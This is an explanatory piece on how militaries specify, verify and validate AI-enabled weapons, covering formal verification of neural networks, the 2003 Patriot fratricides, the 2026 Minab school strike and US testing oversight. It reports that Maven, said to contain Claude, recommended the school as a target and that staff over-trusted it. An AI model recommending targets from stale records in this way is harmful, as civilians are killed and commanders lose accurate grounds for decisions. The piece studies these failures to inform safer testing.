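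Soldiers also learn to recognise tanks from examples, and no army demands a complete rule from them, which is a good reason not to reject a classifier merely because its specification is incomplete. But an instructor can usually guess what will confuse a soldier, such as fog or an unfamiliar vehicle, whereas a classifier can also change its answer because of changes in an image too small for a person to notice. In a survey of engineers that Pullum cites, the main difficulties with machine learning included such erratic behaviour on untested data and the lack of an *oracle*, a reliable way to decide what the correct output is.

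### Other ways to write the specification

Engineers usually respond by specifying a performance rate instead of a rule. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of requiring a system to detect stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%. They suggest adding a level of confidence, such as 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%. The example drone's requirement of 95 in 100 is also a performance rate, and engineers can check it as far as the number and variety of their trials allow.

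However, a rate is only meaningful for a particular collection of cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a report on a yearly contest for programs that prove properties of neural networks, includes a network trained on German traffic signs. It classified about 96% of German test images correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed all types of sign that the German collection lacked. If a specification demands "95 of every 100 armoured vehicles" but does not define which vehicles count, a developer and an army could disagree about whether a system meets it, even if both have honest data.

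An average can also hide a complete failure. If one new type makes up 5% of the enemy's vehicles, the drone could miss every one of them and still reach 95% overall. The specification could instead require 95% for each combination of conditions, but 10 vehicle types, 4 kinds of light, 5 backgrounds and 3 kinds of camouflage make 600 combinations. Showing 95% in each with 95% confidence would take 59 correct recognitions in a row per combination, or 35,400 in total. Stored photographs make this easier, but only if they cover all 600 combinations.

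Developers can also write requirements for the data. For example, they can require that the training collection contain at least 500 photographs of each vehicle type in snow, and that two people agree on every label. Engineers can verify this by counting before anyone trains a network, which takes little effort and is worth doing. But a data requirement does not control what the network learns. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting settings can disagree about a picture unlike any in the collection. Pullum notes that nobody can guarantee when a data set is large enough, and that even a very large one is inadequate if it leaves out part of the conditions of use. The list of conditions also depends on what experts think of, and Jöckel and colleagues mention snow-covered traffic signs as a case that developers could easily overlook.

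### Limits that ordinary code enforces

The most dependable requirements avoid recognition altogether. The example drone could carry a short, conventional program that stands between the classifier and the explosive charge. Before each attack, the program would check that

- the drone is inside the search area
- less than 40 minutes have passed since launch
- the operator has not sent a stop command
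- the classifier's score is above the chosen threshold.

If any check fails, the drone does not attack. A programmer wrote these checks, so engineers can read them, test values on both sides of each boundary and sometimes prove that the program cannot bypass them. Jöckel and colleagues likewise leave the code that runs before and after a trained model to ordinary software testing.

Such limits hold however badly the classifier performs. If it labelled every tree a tank, the drone might attack trees, but the program would still block any attack outside the search area. Narrowing the search area can also considerably increase the share of flagged vehicles that are lawful targets. In the earlier example, the drone flagged 298 of 20,000 vehicles, and only a third of those were lawful targets. If the commander drew a smaller area containing half the targets but only a tenth of the other vehicles,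 the same classifier would flag about 50 targets and 20 other vehicles, so 71% of the flagged vehicles would be lawful targets.

The limits depend on the drone's sensors, though. If the enemy broadcasts false satellite navigation signals, the drone may calculate that it is inside the search area when it is several kilometres away, and the program will apply its rule to the wrong position. The specification should also state what the drone does when its position sources give different readings. Engineers can verify that the program follows this rule, but not that the readings will differ whenever one of the sources is wrong.

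A more serious problem is that no simple program can enforce "do not attack a bus". An engineer could get a little closer by having the program estimate an object's length from the drone's height and the object's size in the image, then block attacks on anything shorter than five metres. That would rule out people and most cars, but not buses, and the program would probably rely on another trained network to outline the object it measures. Enforced limits are well worth having because they can confine the harm that a mistaken classifier does, but the classifier still determines what the drone attacks within them.

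### How formal verification works

*Formal verification* is a kind of analysis that uses mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a chosen region. Engineers have long applied it to conventional code, and researchers now also apply it to neural networks.

A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two internal units, *A* and *B*, and its output *y* is their sum:

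*A* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*B* = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *A* + *B*

ReLU, short for *rectified linear unit*, is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

If *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 0.2, then *A* is 0.7, *B* is 0 and *y* is 0.7. A tester could try a million more pairs of inputs and never see *y* exceed 1.5. This would be reassuring, but it would not rule out a violation at an untested pair.

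*Interval bounds* cover all the pairs at once. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is smallest at 0 − 1 = −1 and largest at 1 − 0 = 1, so *A* lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning applies to *B*, so their sum *y* is at most 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, the calculation neither proves nor disproves the property. The bound is too loose because it allows *A* and *B* to both be 1. This can't happen because *A* is 1 only if *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and then *B* is 0.

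Splitting the problem into two cases removes the looseness:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then *B* = 0 and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then *A* = 0 and *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

Every pair of inputs belongs to one of these cases, so *y* is never more than 1. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

If the property had been that *y* is never more than 0.8, a search would have found a *counterexample*, such as *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, which gives *y* = 1. A verification program can therefore end with a proof, end with a counterexample, or run out of time.

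A verification program can run out of time because each ReLU can be either on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2^*n* combinations. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. A good program avoids checking most combinations because one split often settles several ReLUs, as it did in the small network.

### A collision-avoidance system for aircraft

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, and explored replacing it with neural networks that needed less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that these were not enough to show that a network never makes a mistake between the simulated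 cases.

The prototype consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. These networks are very small by today's standards, but the specialised tools of the time could handle only about 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Each network received five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It produced five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The prototype gave the advice with the lowest score.

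Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues built, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some ReLUs temporarily have impossible values and then tries to repair them. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. The researchers found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

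The researchers used Reluplex to check ten properties, some on one network and others on dozens, for a total of 171 combinations of property and network. It proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 it settled took about ten days of computing. For 42 networks, it proved that under specified conditions they never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. For one network, it proved that the advice is always "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

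Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 concerned a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later learned that a violation was acceptable, because the networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice, even if that had been a turn. Even for a problem with only five inputs, experts had specified a requirement that the system did not need to meet.

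Reluplex also rounds numbers as it calculates these proofs. The researchers monitored the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer.

ACAS Xu was much easier to specify than the example drone because its inputs are physical quantities. "Approaching from the left" corresponds to a range of angles and "near" to a range of distances, whereas no range of the drone's pixel values corresponds to "tank".

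### How far the methods have come

Verification programs have improved greatly since then. Since 2020 researchers have compared them in a yearly competition that includes ACAS Xu as a standard problem. In 2026 each of the 186 ACAS Xu combinations of network and property had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas some had originally taken days. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 edition had 13 programs and 30 sets.

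The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses graphics processors to calculate bounds tighter than simple intervals, and splits the problem when the bounds are still too loose, much as in the small network above. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding agent write it over two months, so building a competitive verification program no longer requires years of specialist work.

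The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It came with only 18 problems, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. A network could be in the competition without any program proving anything about it. The 94% also depends on the choice of problems, since submitters often simplified the networks first. The problem set closest to the drone's task used a simplified object detector that took images of only 52 by 52 pixels.

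A group of image classifiers in the same competition gives a better idea of how much accuracy developers give up to obtain proofs. Researchers had trained them to make proofs easier, using 32-by-32-pixel pictures of ten kinds of object. One classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66% of the test pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer would remain correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Similar networks trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, only about 3% of the scale, classified about 57% of the pictures correctly, and the proofs covered about 35%.

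These figures come from small networks and simple pictures, so they don't transfer directly to the drone, but they suggest that an army that insisted on proofs might have to accept a worse classifier.

Verification programs also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Rounding is still a problem because the drone's processor may round differently from the computer that checked the network, which can matter when two scores are almost equal. The organisers hope eventually to require programs to write out their proofs so that other software can check them. A defence ministry that wanted to rely on a proof would have good reason to require this too.

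### What a proof about pixels leaves out

Most proofs about image classifiers concern *robustness*. A verification program takes a photograph and proves that the classifier's answer stays the same even if every pixel changes slightly. With 32-by-32-pixel pictures and changes of up to 2 steps, a single proof can cover about 10^2147 different images, more than any amount of testing could.

To a person, however, all those images look like the same photograph. If the tank turns or the drone moves sideways, many pixels change by far more than 2 steps, especially where the dark vehicle meets a bright field. The new picture lies outside the region, so the proof doesn't apply to it. One set of competition problems deals with camera movement directly, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers that distance in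 less than a millionth of a second.

Robustness is also different from correctness. A classifier that answers "armoured vehicle" to every image would pass a robustness check on any photograph, because no change to the pixels could alter its answer, but it would get every photograph of a bus wrong. A proof that starts from a correctly classified photograph shows that the classifier is right about that photograph and its near copies, but not that it is right about photographs of other tanks.

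Some researchers have tried to define more useful regions by adding a second network that generates images. In one set of competition problems, the generator slants a handwritten digit by varying amounts, and the verification program tries to prove that the classifier recognises every slanted version. A developer could in principle do the same with a generator that shows a tank from all angles and in all weather. The proof would then cover every image the generator can produce. But if the generated smoke looked different from real smoke, the proof might not apply to real conditions, just as results from a poor simulator might not.

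Robustness proofs may help against an enemy who can make tiny changes to the drone's image data, but they offer little protection against netting or paint, which change many pixels by large amounts. A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, treats formal methods as a complement to testing, not a replacement.

Formal verification is more promising for the parts of a drone that have only a few inputs. The competition includes networks that control machines described by two to six numbers, such as position and speed, and some of the properties to be verified cover every state the machine is permitted to be in. One of these networks steers a simplified four-rotor drone, whose motion is computed by another small network that only approximates the physics. An army could use such methods to check that its drone stays stable in flight and still need photographs and trials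 to find out what the drone will attack.

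## Validation and the conditions of war

A drone can meet every requirement in its verification matrix and still fail validation because it does not suit the unit that receives it. Two versions of the example drone show how much validation can differ from engineering verification.

An army specifies the first version for the desert, where vehicles stand in the open and the air is usually clear. The drone meets every requirement. The army then sends it to a city, where buildings hide vehicles until the drone is almost overhead and satellite navigation signals bounce off the walls. The engineers' records are still accurate, but the drone does not suit its new task.

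The second version has to fly 40 kilometres and manages only 34, so it fails engineering verification. But the unit that uses it never launches from more than 20 kilometres away, and the drone does everything else the soldiers need, so it is valid for that unit. It may no longer be valid if enemy artillery forces the unit to launch from further back. Validation always refers to particular users and conditions. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, similarly argues that military AI systems "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract".

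Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a different sense. They often divide their labelled photographs into three sets: one to train the classifier, a second, called the validation set, to compare versions and choose settings, and a third for a final test. They can do all of this without involving soldiers. "Validation accuracy of 96%" therefore means that the classifier was right on 96% of the photographs developers used to choose it. This figure tends to overstate the chosen version's accuracy. If twenty versions were all truly 95% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 96.3% on 1,000 photographs.

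### When use differs from the tests

Distribution shift is the most general obstacle to validation, because in use the drone will meet situations unlike those in its tests. Let *e*₁ be the drone's error rate in situations like those in its tests, *e*₂ its error rate in unfamiliar situations, and *s* the share of unfamiliar situations in use. Its overall error rate in use is

(1 − *s*) × *e*₁ + *s* × *e*₂

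If the drone errs 5% of the time in familiar situations and 50% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and 30% of situations are unfamiliar, it errs 18.5% of the time overall. The tests measure only the 5% error rate, and nobody knows before the war how common unfamiliar situations will be or how often the drone will err in them.

A change in the base rate can also ruin performance, even when every image looks familiar. Suppose one vehicle in five is a target in the desert but one in 1,000 is in the city. For a classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier base-rate example, the share of flagged vehicles that are targets would drop from 96% in the desert to 9% in the city.

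The correct response to the same image can differ from one war to another. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks. A drone that recognises T-72s perfectly would be safe to use where only the enemy has them, but it could destroy its own side's tanks where both armies do.

The Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the US military uses to analyse intelligence and propose targets, appears to be much less accurate in poor conditions. According to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The software has probably improved since then, and fog also makes objects harder for people to identify. Still, an army that had seen only the 60% figure would have been badly prepared for Maven's performance in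 bad weather.

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) propose that developers keep a database of each autonomous function in a weapon, with its intended uses and known risks, and update it whenever the intended use changes. The database would not show how a drone meant for the desert performs in a city, but it might prompt someone to raise the question before the drone is used there.

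### An enemy who adapts

Unlike the weather, an enemy adapts to a drone, as in the earlier example of the netting. A drone's average score on a test range may therefore be a poor guide to its performance in the second month of a war.

Ukrainian developers already face such an enemy. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, and it doesn't show how much better a human pilot would do against the same camouflage.

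Conn and colleagues expect a similar response to weapons that recognise people. They say testers should consider disguise, camouflage and decoys, and they ask whether the system could tell that a person is wounded or surrendering. The example drone has an equivalent problem with a tank whose crew has climbed out and raised a white flag, because its specification has no category for such a tank.

Deception also puts civilians at risk. If an enemy starts moving ammunition in delivery vans, the developers may retrain the drone to attack such vans. The drone will then perform better against the new tactic but be more dangerous to civilians driving similar vans.

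### Few pictures of real targets

Developers can photograph their own army's tanks as often as they like. For an enemy's newest tank, they may have parade footage and a few satellite images, but nothing taken from a drone's height at dusk with branches on the turret. They can fill the gaps with computer-generated images or photographs of a similar vehicle, but either substitute may differ from the real tank in ways that affect the classifier's output.

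Detailed labels cost money even when pictures are plentiful. Conn and colleagues point out that a data set with too few fine distinctions limits what testers can find out, while a more detailed one takes longer and costs more to make. If every label is "armoured vehicle", testers can't calculate how the drone performs on armoured ambulances.

A simulator can supply missing situations, but it also has to be validated against physical trials. Suppose it predicts a hit rate of 90% in clear weather and 85% in smoke, while trials on the range give 89% and 60%. The simulator is then good enough for planning missions in clear weather but misleading for missions in smoke. The army wanted a simulator for situations like a burning city, where it has no range results to compare with the predictions. Engineers can partly make up for this by testing the parts separately, for instance by filming real smoke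 from a drone, but they still have to assume that the parts combine in the simulator as they would in the city.

### Operators and trust

If the example drone is in its "confirm before attack" mode, its performance depends on the operator as well as the classifier. Suppose the drone flags 100 vehicles as tanks, but 10 of them are buses. An operator who trusts the machine too much and confirms everything attacks all 10 buses. Another operator has seen the drone mistake buses for tanks and probably trusts it too little. This operator rejects any doubtful target, which spares nine of the buses but lets 30 tanks escape.

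Validation has to include the people who will use the weapon, working under the time pressure they will face. It should also include false alarms at a realistic rate, because operators who train on a range where every flagged vehicle is a tank will learn to press "confirm" every time.

### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows several of these problems in one war. It finds incoming missiles and aircraft by radar and launches missiles at them. Its software classified targets using human-written rules, so the case concerns automation in general, not machine learning.

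During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units did well at their main task of stopping ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success, according to the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American fighter, killing three crew members. The software had classified one as an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar signals, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it.

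The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the Tornado's loss in detail. On the night of 22 March the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. The Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent a radio signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

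The Patriot computer worked as programmed. Its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army site, concludes that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

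The two inquiries found failures of several kinds:

| Finding | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|
| The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending Tornado | Specification |
| Largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but friendly flights greatly outnumbered enemy missiles | Validation |
| Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training did not focus on false alarms | Training |
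| The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the cockpit probably did not display | Equipment |
| The battery was missing its own communications equipment and one set of identification codes | Preparation for the mission |

The second row matters most for validation. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30-day campaign, and the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles. The designers had prepared for a massed attack, with perhaps 100 missiles and few friendly aircraft nearby. In such an attack, the same error rate would hardly have mattered, and a crew that hesitated could have died.

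Training exercises had revealed part of the problem in advance. The Board wrote that the military's electronic identification system had performed poorly in many of them, and it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix the system. More trials would not have helped much if commanders did not act on the results they already had.

US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a working transponder would have prevented the attack, but named the fault as only one of several contributory factors. The board's approach is more useful to engineers because transponders will sometimes fail in war, and a system that is safe only when they all work has not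 been validated for those conditions.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That can help only if they have information to base their decisions on. The crew that shot down the Tornado could communicate with its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had one minute to decide, received no reply from the aircraft and had been trained to trust the display, so they would probably have fired under a less automatic procedure too.

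### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and Iranian state media gave higher figures. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings in late November. Most accounts of the American inquiry come from unnamed officials, so they are weaker evidence than a published report.

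The UN mission concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact and that the damage did not come from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door (AP, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). It also cited civil society organisations that considered the most likely explanation to be "failures in target verification, including reliance on outdated intelligence" (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). *Target verification*, a third use of the word, means checking that an intended target is what the attacker believes it to be, and is separate from engineering verification and arms control verification. The mission called the failure reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects its findings.

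The preliminary American inquiry reportedly traced the error to the same cause, an outdated entry in the Defense Intelligence Agency's target data, according to Just Security's summary. The New York Times (2026) reported that the site of the school had originally been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The change of use had been visible in satellite images for years. A Washington Post analysis of the images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible by 2017.

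An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Databases also carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

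AI's role is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that cites people involved in the Pentagon's review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. The Decoder adds that Maven contained Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish what the model contributed to the choice of the school.

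Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, call Minab "a targeting failure, not a malfunction" and describe the humans as deferring to an algorithm. The first description fits the evidence, but investigators have not publicly established the second, which is also hard to reconcile with CNN's account that people overrode computer warnings. If both Bloomberg's and CNN's sources are right, the staff trusted the machine's target proposals but ignored its warnings.

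### How correct software can contribute to a wrong strike

A targeting system could fully meet its specification and still help to cause such a strike. Suppose a system is required to "list all sites recorded as enemy military facilities and rank them by military value", and its database records a school as a naval building. The system lists and ranks the school and still passes engineering verification, because the requirement refers to what the records contain, while the users needed a list of sites that are military facilities today.

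If 1% of the records are out of date, a list of 1,000 sites will contain about ten that are wrong, however well the software works. Staff who drew up the list by hand from the same records would make the same mistakes, but they would work more slowly, and one of them might look at a recent photograph along the way. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Tests of the software alone cannot show whether the organisation used the time saved to check the sites.

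An engineer could write better requirements, such as that the system never recommend a site whose record nobody has reviewed in the past two years, or that a second officer give a reason for overriding a warning. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. Former officials said in the same article that the AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely performed as programmed. If both accounts are right, the fault lay in the specification and in the way people used the system.

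Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. The AI could well help, because software can compare old records with new satellite images far faster than analysts can, but it also needs validation. A sensible start would be to give it hundreds of sites that have changed use, including Minab, with only the images available at the time, and count how many changes it misses.

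### Battlefield use as validation

If validation depends on the conditions of use, and those include an enemy trying to defeat the weapon, then it seems that only war can validate a weapon. There is some evidence for this from Ukraine. The HX-2 drone had a perfect score at a German training area but failed far more often in Ukraine than that score had suggested, then did well again under electronic jamming in Lithuania. Either the manufacturer had fixed the problems by then or the jamming in Lithuania was easier to deal with than Russian jamming. More flights in Ukraine could show which explanation is right in a way that more flights on a range cannot.

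The argument holds for proving that a weapon works, but it is too strong when applied to finding faults. A drone that cannot launch in the cold or loses its video picture in flight will often fail the same way on a test range. Armies need the battlefield only to find the problems that testing misses, which is a reason to do more testing beforehand.

Combat is also a poor way to test a weapon, because nobody chooses the sample and the conditions change from week to week. Success against trenches in open country does not validate a weapon for use in a crowded city. Manufacturers nevertheless advertise combat experience as proof of quality. The AI Now Institute objects to Israeli start-ups marketing AI weapons as "battle-tested", and describes Gaza as a "test kitchen" for systems that may then spread worldwide. It adds that the public cannot see the evaluations because only the providers have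 the details, and they have an interest in favourable results.

The institute's deeper objection is about the people on whom armies try out the weapon. When a new drone fails in Ukraine, a soldier relying on it may die. Ukrainian commanders can at least weigh that risk against having no drone, and their own country suffers much of the harm. Civilians near a target have no say and gain nothing from the trial. In a clinical trial, doctors need the patients' consent and must stop if the treatment does too much harm. No comparable rules protect the residents of a city where an army first uses a targeting system.

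Lewis told O'Connor that militaries that do not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse. After Minab, the US military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. Cohen's sources said that by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. They also said that Central Command had restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid mistakes. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

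An army can learn a lot about a system in war before letting it attack anything. It could fly the example drone over the front with its explosive removed, record every vehicle it would have attacked, and have analysts check the recordings. It could then allow attacks that an operator confirms and later, if the results were good enough, attacks without confirmation in areas with no civilian traffic. Each stage exposes fewer people to untested behaviour than immediate use would. But the enemy has little reason to hide from a drone that never attacks, so in its first unconfirmed attacks the drone will still encounter camouflage and decoys missing from the recordings.

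## Who decides that a weapon has been tested enough

If an army introduces the example drone in stages, somebody has to decide when the drone is ready for the next stage. Test results alone can't determine this, because the army could always run more tests, even after 300 successful flights. In most armed forces, four groups influence the decision.

The company developing a drone tests it first. It knows the drone best, but it also wants to sell it. An *independent tester*, who answers neither to the company nor to the officers buying the drone, then examines how it performs with ordinary soldiers. Testing cannot reduce the failure rate to zero, so an official has to accept the remaining risk by signing a statement that, for instance, one mistaken attack in 500 flights is tolerable for a particular use. Lawyers carry out the legal weapons review, ideally while engineers can still change the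 design.

### What independence adds

Independent testing uses much the same methods as a developer's own testing, but someone other than the developer makes the choices that affect the result. Suppose a drone flies 40 times and hits 30 targets, a rate of 75%. The developer studies the ten misses, blames four on gusts of wind and two on clumsy operators, and records those six flights as "no test". The hit rate is now 30 out of 34, or 88%. The developer may have excluded all six in good faith, but the drone will also face wind and clumsy operators in war. An independent tester would decide what counts as a miss before the first flight, choose the targets and the weather, and be able to report a bad result without losing a sale or a promotion.

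The US Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, in 1983. According to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, it did so after years of embarrassing failures, including the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and M16 rifles that malfunctioned in combat. Its director reports to the defense secretary and Congress. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that lawmakers added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials had allegedly misled them about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

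Even an independent tester works for the state that owns the weapon, so none of these checks is arms control verification. DOT&E tells the American government whether American weapons work, not whether the country complies with a treaty. A Russian official cannot inspect DOT&E's raw data and has little reason to trust its conclusions.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012 and was reissued on 25 January 2023 (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*). In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons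 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The update may change some of the 2023 version's requirements. Under that version, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through engineering verification and validation, as well as realistic developmental and operational tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also need a *senior review* before formal development and another before fielding. The reviewers are the Pentagon's head of policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and an under secretary responsible for research or acquisition. The directive exempts from this review some human-supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy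 secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

The example drone would need both senior reviews, but a version that always asked its operator for confirmation would count as semi-autonomous and need neither. Just Security points out that the military already fields some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", although they can operate fully autonomously. If testers flew such a weapon only with an operator confirming each target, nobody would have measured how it behaves without that confirmation. A commander could then put it into an untested mode by changing an order, without changing the software.

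Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense found that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a new working group, but imposed no major new limits on development. Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly the Pentagon applies the rules. Nine months after the revision, DefenseScoop could report little about which weapons, if any, had gone through a senior review (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

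Separate documents give testers more detailed instructions. The 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems offers advice, while DoDM 5000.101, a manual from December 2024, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon issued both, as it did the directive. But the law requires operational tests to be completed before mass production, so the Pentagon cannot drop that requirement by changing its own policy.

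Britain's main document, JSP 936, has a wider scope, covering all military uses of AI from office software to weapons. The Ministry of Defence issued this directive on dependable AI in 2024, and it requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. NATO's principles of responsible use call for testing throughout a system's life but leave each member to approve its own weapons.

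The difference in scope matters for decision-support systems such as Maven, for which Directive 3000.09 requires no senior review. CSIS proposes treating the whole "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) as a weapon system. Senior officials would then have to consider the target database and the staff's checking procedures together with the missile. Such a review would have matched the failures at Minab better than a review of the missile alone.

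### Cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. In the order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

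A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The main figures are as follows.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |
| Weapon programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |

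On these figures, the office had about two programmes to oversee for each civilian post before the cuts, nearly six immediately afterwards and about four once it had regained some posts. The number of people fell by less than the number of posts, since only 106 of the 126 posts had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so their removal was not a loss of oversight. Others left because DOT&E had decided that it no longer needed to oversee them.

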